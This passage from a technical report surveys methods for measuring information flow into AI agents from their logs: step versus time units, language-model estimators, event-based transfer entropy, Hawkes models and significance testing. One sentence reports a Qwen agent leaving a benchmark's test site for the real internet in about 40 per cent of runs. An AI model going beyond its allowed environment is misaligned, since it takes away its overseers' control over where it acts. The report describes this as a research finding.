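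The value also depends on the unit. If messages and replies alternated strictly, each turn would contain two events, so 0.37 nats per turn would be 0.18 nats per event. The difference is larger for coding agents. With 8.8 model calls per request, as in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the same total flow is almost nine times smaller per call than per request. Published per-step values are comparable only if the studies define a step the same way.

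### Methods for text

Nearly every message in real logs is unique, so counting how often each one precedes a given reply does not work. Two recent methods use language models to avoid this problem, and both measure time in steps.

The first, EELMA, from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), measures the flow from actions to later observations. One step is one action, such as a move in a game, a command to a browser or a call to a tool. For each step in a set of recorded runs, the method takes the current observation, the action and an observation from a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Song and colleagues use to calculate theoretical maxima, the average distance to the later step is nine steps. The method treats nine steps the same whether they take seconds or days.

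A pretrained text-embedding model turns the observations and actions into short lists of numbers. Two small neural networks then learn to match each starting point to its later observation by comparing the true one with observations from other runs. Training produces one score from the current observation alone and another from the current observation and the action. The average difference between the scores estimates how much information the action adds about the future. This estimate describes how the agent actually behaved, whereas the definition by Abel and colleagues takes a maximum over possible agents.

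Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two games where they could calculate the answer directly, a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks. Across positions, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. They then had a language model reword the observations, so that many sentences described the same position. With the reworded observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

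They also applied it to WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now old models. Empowerment rose with task reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not in shopping. Pooled over all domains, the correlation was 0.39.

The step count also affected this comparison through the reward, which is smaller the more steps a run takes. o3 scored below GPT-4o overall partly because it needed more steps for a similar success rate, and a reward that fell with elapsed time could have ranked the models differently. The estimates also responded to behaviour that didn't help the user. Qwen left the test site for the real internet in about 40 per cent of its Reddit runs, which widened the range of pages it reached and raised its empowerment. In a retail customer-service benchmark, small models made invalid tool calls that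 returned varied errors, and they had higher estimates than a larger model. A high estimate shows that actions affected what came next, whether or not the effect was useful.

In a separate test with a hidden login page, the measure averaged 0.27 bits for actions where GPT-4o typed in valid credentials and −0.09 bits for invalid attempts. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimator error.

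The other method measures flow between speakers. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) defines semantic transfer entropy, in which one step is one turn or post. A pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters in the main analyses, calculates how probable the target's next turn is, given the whole conversation. It then repeats the calculation while blocking that turn's attention to the source's recent turns, where attention is the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text. The second result shows how predictable the turn is without the source. The flow, in bits per token, is the difference between the two log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens (the word pieces the model processes) in the turn.

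Blocking leaves the text and its order unchanged, but some of the source's older influence can still reach the prediction through the target's earlier turns. Those turns remain available, and the model computed its representation of them with access to what the source had already said.

Goodall and colleagues tried the measure on three kinds of dialogue:

| Dialogue | Data | History | Flow (bits per token) |
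|---|---|---|---|
| Generated debates | 3,000 conversations of 20 turns | 5 turns | 0.52 from flexible speakers, 0.46 from rigid ones |
| Appeals for charity | 300 conversations | 16 turns | 1.70 from persuader to persuadee, 0.05 in reverse |
| Motivational counselling | 133 sessions | 5 turns | 1.62 from therapist to client in low-quality sessions, 0.76 in high-quality ones |

The researchers chose a history of 16 turns by scanning lengths from 1 to 25 turns and comparing each with shuffled copies of the conversations. In their formula the window is a duration, but in the experiments they measured it in turns, so a five-turn window may span a minute or a week.

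The main results held with two other language models, though the absolute values differed. In the generated debates, the gap between flexible and rigid speakers was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, whereas in the charity appeals the persuader dominated 98 per cent of the conversations. Only 23 of the counselling sessions were of low quality. Several persuasion tactics, including personal stories, were associated with lower information flow. Goodall and colleagues take this to mean that such turns help little in predicting the next answer, and they caution that it does not show the tactics are ineffective.

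For the "ok" agent, semantic transfer entropy should soon approach zero, because after a few identical replies the language model can predict the next one without the messages. For the copying agent, it could approach 0.53 bits per reply, but only if the language model infers the copying rule from the conversation. Otherwise, the estimate would be too low. The result also combines two units, since the history is measured in turns and the value is per token.

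Some researchers count each token as a step, so a 200-token reply is 200 steps. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, describes a language model as a communication channel with feedback and applies Massey's directed information to its token-by-token generation of text. The token is a natural unit for studying the model, but less natural for studying the agent, because the agent's environment usually responds only after a complete tool call or message.

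### Whether the model registers elapsed time

The main argument for counting steps is that a language model's next output depends on the text in its context and the order of that text. Time affects the output only if something in the context reveals it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, point out that a model performs no computation while it waits for input. The model can judge how long it waited for a message only from explicit time markers or the message's length. Length is a poor guide, because a person may think for ten minutes over five words or paste a long document in a second. The length of the model's own output is a better guide to the time spent generating it, because at a steady generation speed the number of tokens is proportional to the time taken.

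They tested whether models use that second relation. Six open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, read 300 pairs of responses and judged which had taken longer to generate. With only the text to go on, they were right in 67 to 92 per cent of cases. The researchers then added accurate token counts and timestamps that gave the longer response the shorter duration. The two smallest models followed the timestamps in 13 and 16 per cent of cases, and two larger ones in 40 and 49 per cent. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning did so in 94 and 99 per cent. Apparently some models rely strongly on length to judge time, while others readily follow timestamps instead. The models were judging other conversations, however, so the task did not test whether a model notices time passing in its own.

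Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, study a situation closer to an agent's. They had GPT-4o generate conversations modelled on hand-written examples for 76 scenarios, ranging from archival records that hardly ever change to stock prices that change within seconds, and kept 1,864 after filtering. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from earlier results or by calling a tool again. The researchers made three versions of each, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and human annotators chose the better action for each version. Removing the cases on which the annotators were undecided left 3,016.

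Without timestamps, the models agreed with the annotators about as often as random guessing would, 50 per cent on the measure used. The versions of a conversation then have identical text, so a model cannot tell a gap of a minute from a gap of a week. Even with a timestamp on every message, the best model stayed below 65 per cent. Prompt instructions helped most models little, while further training on such cases looked more promising.

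For an agent whose context contains no times, these findings support counting steps. Elapsed time cannot directly influence the model's decision, so an analysis of that decision loses nothing by leaving it out. The case is weaker when the context has timestamps. Cheng and colleagues' score measures agreement with people, so a model could respond strongly to the time and still score badly. Newer models, or models trained for the purpose, may also handle time better than those tested in 2025.

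An analyst can check the agent's prompts for dates, timestamps and clock tools. If there are any, the mark can include the elapsed time, for example as "under a minute", "under an hour" or "longer". Steps should follow their order in the context, so a message that a user sends while a tool is running belongs at the point where the model receives it.

### What the order of steps leaves out

The environment keeps changing while the model generates text. An agent bidding in an auction may find a new price after each model call because several others have bid in the meantime. A step count records one observation whether the call took five seconds or fifty. A slower model will see different prices after the same actions, and a step-based analysis will treat the difference as random variation in the environment.

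Time limits have the same effect. Suppose the example agent needs a login that expires when more than 20 minutes have passed since the last message. Gaps between messages average ten minutes, so the login will have expired for e⁻², or 13.5 per cent, of messages. The elapsed time determines exactly which ones, but the order of messages and replies gives no information about this, leaving an uncertainty of 0.40 nats per message. Similarly, a tool call that runs past its time limit returns an error, and the series of steps includes the error but not the slow server response that caused it. If the agent retries after each timeout, it also takes more steps when the server is slow.

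Parallel tool calls have no true order. Four calls that start together can appear in a log in 24 sequences. Sorting them by finish time puts the fast tools first, so if an agent often launches a file read and a web search together, the read will regularly precede the search and seem to predict it. It is safer to treat the batch as a single step whose mark lists the calls without an order, but this creates more symbols. Four categories of tool allow 69 different batches of one to four calls, and a log with plenty of data for four symbols may have too little for 69.

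## Estimating flow from the event times themselves

An event-based estimator keeps the exact event times, which both step counts and equal intervals discard. Spinney and colleagues derived the formula it uses, and Shorten and colleagues built the estimator.

### The formula

The derivation starts with intervals so narrow that none can hold more than one target event. Let λ_X be the target's event rate at a given moment, based on the target's past alone, and λ_XY its rate based on the pasts of both target and source. In an interval of tiny width dt, the chance of a target event is λ_X dt by one prediction and λ_XY dt by the other. Transfer entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two predictions gave to what happened. For an interval with an event and for an empty one, that logarithm is:

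Event: ln(λ_XY dt / λ_X dt) = ln(λ_XY / λ_X)

No event: ln((1 − λ_XY dt) / (1 − λ_X dt)) ≈ (λ_X − λ_XY) dt

If there is an event, the width cancels. An empty interval contributes almost nothing, but nearly all intervals are empty, so their contributions add up to an integral over time. The total for a log with target events at times tᵢ is:

Σ ln(λ_XY(tᵢ) / λ_X(tᵢ)) + ∫ (λ_X − λ_XY) dt

The integral covers the waiting time between events. Spinney and colleagues show that it is zero on average. The rate λ_X is the average of λ_XY over all the source histories that could accompany the target's past, so the two rates have the same mean and their difference averages out. Dividing what remains by the length of the log, τ, gives the transfer entropy rate:

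T(Y→X) = (1/τ) Σ ln(λ_XY(tᵢ) / λ_X(tᵢ))

The sum runs over target events only, and there is no interval width to choose. The formula becomes exact as the log grows if the process is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long log shows its typical behaviour in the right proportions). For the average coding session described earlier, the sum has about 101 terms, one per tool call, instead of 29,500, one per one-second interval.

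The agent that answers messages with "ok" replies 6 times an hour on average, but at a rate of 60 an hour while one message is pending. Each minute with one message pending therefore contributes (6 − 60)/60, or −0.9 nats, and each minute with none pending contributes (6 − 0)/60, or 0.1 nats. A typical ten-minute cycle has nine idle minutes and one minute of waiting, so these contributions cancel. The reply itself adds ln 10, about 2.3 nats.

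Contributions from waits and events need not cancel within a single stretch of the log. If a reply takes five minutes, the wait contributes −4.5 nats because the message made a prompt reply likely and none came. That outweighs the reply's own contribution. An event can also lower the total, as in a simulation by Spinney and colleagues where the target produced an event when the source's history had made one less likely.

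### When the limit holds

Spinney and colleagues assumed that the interval-based values converge as the intervals shrink. *A Development of Continuous-Time Transfer Entropy* (Cooper and Edgar, 2019) proves when they do. It keeps the length of the history fixed in seconds, so the number of intervals in it grows as the intervals narrow. It requires, among other conditions, that whatever is impossible given the target's past alone is also impossible given both pasts, and that the information accumulated over the stretch stays below a fixed bound for all sufficiently narrow intervals. Under the paper's conditions, the sum of the interval-based values converges to the continuous-time value if and only if that value is finite. The theorem concerns true probabilities, so it does not help an analyst who has to estimate them from a finite log.

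The flow can be infinite. Suppose an agent answers every message exactly 60 seconds after it arrives. Given the messages, the time of each reply is certain, but given only the earlier replies, a reply at any exact moment has probability zero, so the ratio in the formula is infinite. Spinney and colleagues found the same result in a model of two nerve cells, where the flow grew without limit as the response became certain or the window in which it could occur shrank to zero.

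On a real log, timestamp precision limits how large the value can be. For the agent with the 60-second delay, timestamps to the nearest second give ln 600, or 6.4 nats per reply, because one second in 600 contains a reply. Timestamps to the nearest millisecond give 13.3 nats. An automatic responder with a fixed delay can therefore produce a very large value that mostly reflects clock precision.

### The true flow for the example agent

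The "ok" agent's past replies do not help predict its next one, because delaying each message in a Poisson process by an independent random amount gives another Poisson process with the same rate. λ_X is therefore always 6 an hour.

Knowing the message history changes the predicted reply rate. If reply delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, a message that is still pending has the same chance of being answered in the next second, however long it has waited. Each pending message therefore adds 60 replies per hour to the predicted rate, so λ_XY is 60 times the number of pending messages. The analyst can calculate this number by subtracting the replies so far from the messages so far.

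Usually only one message is pending when the agent replies, and the log ratio is ln(60/6), or 2.30 nats. The number of other messages waiting follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1, because six messages arrive per hour and each waits one minute.

| Other messages pending | Share of replies | Reply rate (per hour) | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 60 | 2.30 |
| One | 9.0% | 120 | 3.00 |
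| Two | 0.5% | 180 | 3.40 |

The weighted average is 0.905 × 2.30 + 0.090 × 3.00 + 0.005 × 3.40, or about 2.37 nats per reply. At six replies an hour, the transfer entropy rate is 14.2 nats an hour. One-minute intervals, the best of the four widths calculated earlier, gave 3.7 nats an hour, about a quarter as much. Counting turns gives zero for the same agent because every reply has the same text.

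The value also depends on the agent's speed. If the mean delay were 30 seconds instead of a minute, the flow would rise to about 3.03 nats per reply, although every reply would still answer one message. When replies are quicker, the time of a message predicts the time of its reply more precisely, and the formula counts that precision as information. Two agents that depend equally on their messages can therefore have different values.

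### Splitting the flow into timing and content

The formula above treats all target events alike. Spinney and colleagues derived it from a more general one for jump processes, which move between distinct states at irregular times. In the general formula, each possible new state has its own rate, given the past. For an agent, the state can be the mark of its latest event together with a running count of events, so that the state changes even when two marks in a row are identical.

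The rate W(m) of events with mark m is the overall event rate multiplied by the probability that an event at that moment carries the mark:

W(m) = λ × p(m)

*Byte-token Enhanced Language Models for Temporal Point Processes Analysis* (2025) uses the same kind of joint rate over time and type to predict sequences of events. In the transfer entropy formula, W takes the place of λ, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

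ln(W_XY(m) / W_X(m)) = ln(λ_XY / λ_X) + ln(p_XY(m) / p_X(m))

The term with the event rates measures how much the source helps predict when the agent acts. The term with the probabilities measures how much the source helps predict what the agent does, given that it acts at that moment. Either term can be negative for a single event, but neither is negative on average.

In the version of the example where the reply copies a yes or a no, yes replies and no replies each come at 3 an hour when no message is pending. When one yes message is pending, yes replies come at 54 an hour and no replies at 6, because the agent gets the bit wrong one time in ten.

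| Reply | Share | Rate from past replies | Rate with one message pending | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 3 | 54 | 2.89 |
| Wrong | 10% | 3 | 6 | 0.69 |

The average is 2.67 nats per reply, with 2.30 from timing and 0.37 from content. Including the moments when several messages are pending raises the timing part to 2.37, as before, and the total to about 2.74 nats per reply, or 16.4 nats an hour. Timing makes up about 87 per cent of this total.

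The 0.37 does not account for overlapping messages. If a yes and a no are both pending, the next reply is equally likely to be either, so the messages don't help predict its content. Allowing for overlap lowers the content part to at most 0.35 nats and hardly changes the share.

That share depends on how fast the agent is. With a mean delay of one second and the same error rate, the timing part would be 6.4 nats and its share about 95 per cent. The share therefore does not show that timing matters more to the user, who probably cares more about getting the right answer.

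The split is more useful for distinguishing agents that depend on their environment in different ways. If an agent posts at every half-hourly heartbeat, whether or not anyone has written, and bases each post on the latest messages, the messages influence only the content of its posts, whereas for the "ok" agent they influence only the timing. An agent that waits for a person before every tool call, but always runs the same sequence of tools, would also have flow only in its timing.

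### From the formula to an estimator

The formula needs two event rates at each target event, but a log contains only events. Estimating a rate directly is difficult because it requires knowing how often events follow a particular history, and an exact history of gaps almost never occurs twice.

The history is the series of gaps described earlier, counted back from the moment under study. In the log at the start of the report, the target is the agent's own events (the tool call and the memory write), and the source is its inputs (the message and the tool result). At 09:14:53, when the agent writes its note, the target's history is 44 seconds, and the source's is 4 seconds, then 44. At 11:00:00, when nothing happens, the target's history is 6,307 seconds, and the source's is 6,311, then 44. Covering the same period with one-second intervals would take 6,355 intervals for each stream.

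Shorten and colleagues then reverse the question with Bayes' rule. Instead of asking how likely an event is after a given history, they ask how much more often that history occurs just before events than at arbitrary moments. The rate after history h is the number of target events that follow h, divided by the time the process spends with history h:

rate(h) = average rate × p_E(h) / p_R(h)

Here p_E is the density of histories just before target events, and p_R is their density at moments chosen without regard to the target's events. As a check, the "ok" agent has at least one message pending just before every reply, but at only 9.5 per cent of arbitrary moments. Its reply rate when something is pending is therefore 6 × 1/0.095, or about 63 an hour. This is slightly above 60 because two messages are sometimes pending together.

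With x for the target's history and y for the source's, the formula becomes:

T(Y→X) = average rate × mean of ln{ [p_E(x,y) / p_R(x,y)] / [p_E(x) / p_R(x)] }

The mean is over target events, and the average rate is the number of these events divided by the length of the log. The analyst now needs to estimate four densities and no rates. To get samples for the densities, the program records the history before every target event and at a set of other moments.

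A nearest-neighbour method estimates each density. For every target event, it measures the distance to the k-th most similar history, both among the histories before events and among those at the other moments. A short distance means that such histories are common. Suppose each history is a single gap, the two samples are the same size, and the k-th neighbour is 2 seconds away among the event histories and 20 seconds away among the others. The estimated density is then ten times higher before events. If each history had d gaps, the same distances would give a ratio of 10ᵈ. The method is accurate if the density is roughly constant within the distance searched.

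Shorten and colleagues add two refinements. They use the same search radius for both samples, set by whichever k-th neighbour is further away, and count how many histories fall inside it, so that the errors in the two densities partly cancel. They also exclude neighbours whose histories overlap in time with the history under study. Two tool calls a few seconds apart share most of their past, and counting each as evidence for the other would treat one stretch of the log as two independent cases. Their program is free to use, and the analyst has to choose these settings:

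| Setting | Effect | Value in their test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target history | Number of past target gaps | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Source history | Number of past source gaps | 1 |
| Neighbours (k) | More neighbours give a steadier but coarser estimate | 4 |
| Other moments | Size of the comparison sample | Same as the number of target events |
| Distance | How to compare two histories | Sum of the absolute differences between gaps |

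The other moments can be random or evenly spaced. Shorten and colleagues spaced them evenly in their experiments. Random moments are safer for an agent with a heartbeat, because evenly spaced ones could keep falling at the same point in its cycle.

Gaps between an agent's events run from milliseconds to hours, so one long gap can dominate the distance between two histories. If their recent gaps are nearly identical but an older gap is eight hours in one and nine in the other, the sum of differences makes them look very far apart. Taking logarithms of the gaps reduces this effect without changing the true flow, because the same transformation applies to the histories before events and at other moments, and cancels in the ratio. Coarse timestamps can also make two histories identical, which gives a distance of zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Analysts who use nearest-neighbour methods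 commonly avoid this by adding random noise smaller than the timestamps' precision.

### The benchmark

Shorten and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data. Source events arrive at random, on average once every two time units. After each one, the target's event rate rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 5.5 over half a time unit, then falls back to 0.5 over the next half. Spinney and colleagues' numerical method gives a true transfer entropy rate of 0.5076 nats per time unit for this process. The simulated logs contained from 100 to a million target events.

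With one past gap for each stream, the event-based estimate settled slightly above the true value. With two or three past target gaps, it converged close to 0.5076. The extra gaps help because target events cluster after a source event, so several recent ones suggest that the rate is still high. With only one target gap, the estimate misses some of what the target's own past could predict and attributes it to the source.

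On the same simulation, with a history of one time unit, the interval-based estimate settled near half the true value at an interval width of 0.2. At a width of 0.1, it had not converged after a million target events and was not approaching the true value. Ten intervals for each stream produce 2²⁰ possible patterns, about as many as there were events. Intervals also hide when the source event happened within each interval, which matters when the rate rises elevenfold in half a time unit.

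In a second simulation the streams were independent, so the true flow was zero. The event-based estimate stayed close to zero even in short logs, while the interval-based estimate was far too high in short logs and fell towards zero only with more data. The event-based estimate varied a lot between runs when it used one neighbour and much less when it used five.

These simulations use simple processes with fixed rules, so they show that the method can recover a known value from event times, but not how it performs on agents. *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development* applied the method to networks of rat nerve cells growing on arrays of 59 electrodes. The analysis used only overnight recordings, because shorter ones did not contain enough data. In the four cultures presented in detail, no pair of electrodes had a significant flow on the first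 recording day. By the last day, more than 1,000 of the 3,422 possible pairs did in each culture, and the average flow was between 0.06 and 0.1 nats per second. The true flows between the nerve cells are unknown, so the recordings cannot confirm that these values are accurate.

### Text, short logs and changing behaviour

The estimator of Shorten and colleagues uses only event times, but most of what an agent does is recorded in the marks. Event types can be included as separate streams. The total flow is then the sum of the flows into each event type, provided that each estimate also accounts for the past of all the other types. For the copying agent, the analyst would estimate the flow into the yes replies and the flow into the no replies, using separate streams of yes and no messages. Each stream adds at least one gap to the history, so five types of tool call and two types of message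 need at least seven gaps. Nearest-neighbour estimates need much more data as the history gets longer, because the samples spread out and even the closest neighbours are no longer very similar.

Text cannot be handled this way, because nearly every message would be its own type. Since the flow splits into timing and content, the event-based estimator could measure the timing part and a language model the content part. The semantic transfer entropy of Goodall and colleagues already measures the flow in text, in bits per token. At half a bit per token, a reply of 20 tokens would have a content flow of 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, about three times the timing part of the example. The language model would also need the event times in its context for the two parts to add up correctly. No published study appears to have combined the two methods.

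Other models handle event times and free text together. *Advances in Temporal Point Processes* (2025), a survey of statistical models for event sequences, describes a group of these built on large language models. One of them represents event times as text for the language model to process. An analyst could train such a model with and without the source's events and compare the probabilities it gives to the target's next event. This would estimate transfer entropy, with accuracy limited by how well the model predicts.

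The number of events also limits these estimates. At about 1,000 replies a week, the example agent would need 19 years to reach the million events in the largest benchmark. A single coding session contains far fewer events. An analyst can pool sessions, but this assumes that different users' agents respond to messages and tool results in the same way. The shortage is worse for rare events, such as deleting a file or contacting an outside server, which are often the ones an operator wants to understand.

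The formula also assumes that the process stays the same over time. Agents change when a developer updates the model, edits the prompt or adds a tool, and they may change gradually as their memory fills. If an update halved the mean delay of the example agent midway through a log, the true flow per reply would rise from 2.37 to 3.03 nats, and a single estimate for the whole log would fall between the two. The analyst can split the log at a known update, which leaves fewer events in each part, but a gradual change has no single date at which to split. Daily rhythms in messages and replies also violate the assumption and can produce false flow, so the estimate needs a significance test.

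### Event-sequence models on agent logs

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated event-based transfer entropy from an AI agent's log. The closest work fits a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily changes the rate of later ones:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − s), summed over past events at times s

The baseline μ is the rate without any past events, and the function φ describes how the effect of an event fades.

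Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, used this kind of model to predict coding agents' mistakes. They took 163 sessions from five software projects in AgentLogs, a collection of coding-agent traces from GitHub, and labelled two kinds of incident: false statements about the project, and actions that the agent could not validly take, such as reading a file from the wrong path. The model measured time in minutes. They tested it on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents, against a baseline that used the project and the age of the session but not earlier incidents. Including the history of incidents improved the score for predicting incident times by 10.0 nats (90 per cent interval 3.0 to 17.6). When the score also included the type of incident, the improvement was 15.3 nats (6.1 to 25.2).

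Yan and colleagues' score rewards a high predicted rate at actual incidents and penalizes it over the whole observation period. The formula of Spinney and colleagues has the same two terms before the waiting time cancels. Including the type corresponds to adding content to timing. However, the comparison measures how well past incidents predict new ones, not how much information flows from the environment to the agent. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They selected the sessions, their labels are provisional, and they had explored other versions of the model before settling on the test data.

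They also analysed 950 benchmark runs that had no timestamps for individual steps, so they had to count decisions instead. The history of failures improved the prediction by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions. The two results come from different logs and use different units, so they do not show which time base works better.

An analyst could also estimate transfer entropy by fitting one model with the source's events and one without, then putting their rates into the formula. The result depends on whether the model's form suits the agent. In a basic Hawkes process, events can only raise later rates. For the "ok" agent, each message would raise the reply rate to 60 an hour, and the extra rate would fade over about a minute whether or not the agent had already replied. By my arithmetic, the best such model recovers about 1.5 of the 2.37 nats per reply, because it cannot lower the rate after the agent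 replies. Yan and colleagues allow negative effects in the models they use for prediction. Neural point processes, which replace the fixed formula for the rate with a neural network, can learn such effects from data. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2026) applies them to logs of business processes, where each entry has a time and a type of activity, as in agents' logs.

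Other researchers use Hawkes processes to run simulated agents. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), the process determines who acts next and when, and a language model then writes the text. The process depends only on the times and senders of earlier events, so the text of a message can influence what others write but not when they write. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) adopted a similar approach for simulated email networks after finding that language-model agents respond too readily when a program prompts them at regular intervals. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the language model some control over timing. The process proposes hours in which an agent might act, and the model confirms or rejects each one and picks the task.

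These simulations could test the estimator on logs with realistic text, but they are not evidence about deployed agents, whose timing depends on users, tools and schedulers. In *HawkesLLM*, for example, explicit rules set the timing, so a researcher could calculate the true timing flow and compare it with the estimate, as Shorten and colleagues did with their simulated processes.

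## Separating real flow from shared schedules and short logs

A transfer entropy estimate can be positive even when neither process influences the other, because estimates from short logs are often too high and two processes on the same schedule can predict each other. An analyst therefore needs to know what value the same method would give if there were no flow.

Suppose one heartbeat wakes two agents. An inbox agent starts at once, and a calendar agent starts three minutes later, with a standard deviation of ten seconds. Neither reads anything the other writes. The heartbeat is due every half hour, but other work delays it, so the gaps between wake-ups have a standard deviation of five minutes. The calendar agent's own past predicts its next start with an error of about five minutes, and adding the inbox agent's start reduces that error to ten seconds. If both errors are normally distributed,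 the transfer entropy from the inbox agent to the calendar agent is ln(300/10), or 3.4 nats per wake-up. That is more than the 2.37 nats per reply for the "ok" agent, which does respond to its messages.

With a punctual heartbeat, most of this false flow would disappear, because the calendar agent's earlier starts would predict its next one almost as well as the inbox agent does. This requires an estimate that includes enough of those earlier starts. If it includes only the latest one, that start's ten-second error adds to the prediction error, and a false flow of ln √2, or 0.35 nats, remains.

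The heartbeat is a common driver, a process that influences both the source and the target, like the person in the first section who posts each job to two agents. Adding the heartbeat's times to both terms of the formula again brings the true transfer entropy to zero. An estimate from a finite log will still differ from zero, so the analyst needs to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

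### What a surrogate has to preserve

A surrogate is an artificial data set in which the analyst has removed the flow under test and kept everything else. The analyst estimates transfer entropy on the real log, then on many surrogates. The p-value is the share of surrogates that give a higher value than the real log. Shorten and colleagues used 100 surrogates in their larger tests and accepted a flow if the p-value was below 0.05. Estimates from good surrogates also have the same bias as the real estimate, so subtracting their average from it gives a corrected value, known as effective transfer entropy.

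Analysts have traditionally made surrogates by shifting the source in time or shuffling its histories. After a shift of several hours, the inbox agent's starts no longer fall three minutes before the calendar agent's. If the formula leaves out the heartbeat, the surrogates give values near zero while the real log gives 3.4 nats, so the flow appears significant. This result only rejects the hypothesis that the two agents' events are unrelated, which was already false because of the heartbeat. It doesn't answer the analyst's question of whether the inbox agent adds any information once the heartbeat is known.

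The difference is visible in the formulas. Let X be the target's present, Y the source's past, and Z the pasts of the target and the driver:

No flow, given the driver: p(X, Y | Z) = p(X | Z) p(Y | Z)

Shifted source: p(X, Y | Z) = p(X | Z) p(Y)

The shift replaces p(Y | Z) with p(Y), which breaks the source's link to the heartbeat as well as to the target. Conditioning the estimate on the heartbeat does not fully solve this. The true value is then zero for both the real and the shifted log, but the estimator's bias depends on how closely the source follows the heartbeat. In simulations by Shorten and colleagues, this bias alone made estimates from the original data much higher than those from the shifted surrogates.

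Their alternative, local permutation, exchanges source histories only between similar situations. For each target event, the program searches a sample of arbitrary moments for the ten whose target and driver histories are most similar to the event's, picks one at random, and gives the event the source history from that moment. It avoids using the same source history twice when possible.

Suppose a calendar agent starts 3 minutes and 5 seconds after a heartbeat. The program looks for other moments about that long after a heartbeat, and at each of them the inbox agent also started about 3 minutes and 5 seconds earlier. The exchange changes almost nothing, so the surrogates give about the same value as the real log, and the test finds no flow. If the calendar agent instead waited for the inbox agent to finish, which takes a different time on each run, the finishing times would differ across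 those moments. The exchange would then break the connection between the agents, and the surrogate values would drop below the real one.

The method needs close matches. With several drivers and a long history, a short log may contain no two similar moments. The ten nearest moments will then have different driver histories, so the exchange will weaken the source's link to the drivers, and the test will start to have the same fault as the time shift.

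### The noisy-copy experiment

Shorten and colleagues tested local permutation on a simulated driver with two followers. The driver produces an event about once per time unit, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An early follower copies each event after a delay of 0.25 and a late follower copies it after 0.5, each with a random error. The early follower's events regularly precede the late follower's by 0.25 but have no effect on them. Each estimate used 50,000 target events, with ten runs per case.

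| Flow tested | True flow | Event times, local permutation | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver to late follower, given the early follower | Yes | p-value of zero in every run | Significant in every run |
| Early follower to late follower, given the driver | None | p-values spread broadly above zero | Significant in every run |

When there is no flow, the p-values should be widely spread, because the real estimate is one more draw from the same distribution as the surrogates.

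The interval-based method used intervals of 0.05 time units, with seven each for the target, the source and the driver, and the usual search for the best delay. The researchers first paired it with time-shifted surrogates, then replaced these with a form of local permutation for binary data. The results were identical, so the better surrogates did not correct the estimate. This is probably because an interval does not record exactly when the driver's event occurred within it, so the early follower's events supply some of the missing timing, and the method counts that as flow.

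More data can make a false detection of flow more certain. In another simulation, a model nerve cell received 6, 12 or 18 background inputs that shared an activity level, which changed every half second. Agents that serve the same user similarly share busy and quiet periods. With 1,000 or more target events, the interval-based method with time shifts detected a flow in all 30 runs from a further source that was not connected to the cell. The event-based method with local permutation kept the false alarm rate at the chosen level. With 6 or 12 background inputs, it needed around 10,000 target events to tell connected from unconnected sources reliably. With 18, it still missed more than half of the sources that suppress the target's activity.

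A regular target is hard to analyse even when the influence on it is real. Shorten and colleagues simulated a three-part nerve circuit modelled on one in crustaceans, in which one cell fires in rhythmic bursts whatever the others do. Another cell only makes those bursts come slightly earlier or later, as a busy tool might do to a scheduled agent. Across nine runs of 20,000 target events each, the event-based method made two errors, both missed connections. In every run, the interval-based method reported a connection that did not exist.

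### How many events an agent's log contains

The calendar agent wakes every half hour, so 50,000 wake-ups would take almost three years. Tool calls are more frequent, but a single session has far too few. *AgentLogs* (2026), the collection of GitHub traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session with a non-empty log. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds behaviour tests for agents from real deployment logs, gives averages for Claude Code and OpenClaw. The table shows how many average sessions would be needed to match the simulations.

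| Logs | Tool calls per session | Sessions for 10,000 calls | Sessions for 50,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceDance*, OpenClaw | 22.2 | 450 | 2,250 |
| *AgentLogs* | 45.6 | 220 | 1,100 |
| *TraceDance*, Claude Code | 52.4 | 190 | 950 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 101 | 100 | 500 |

These are averages, and a few long sessions raise them. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data is much shorter, because it has only one request and an average request takes about 11 tool calls. Collecting enough rare calls takes even more sessions. Code review and scanning tools make up 2.1 per cent of the calls in *AgentLogs*, or about one per session, so collecting 10,000 of them would take over 10,000 sessions.

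The simulations do not give a minimum number of events for agents. A strong, simple dependence, like the "ok" agent's, may show up in a few hundred events, while a weak one with many drivers could need more than 50,000. An analyst can check whether a log is long enough by simulating logs of the same length, with flow of about the suspected strength, and counting how often the test detects it. If the test usually misses the simulated flow, a non-significant result on the real log is very weak evidence that flow is absent.

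### Pooling runs

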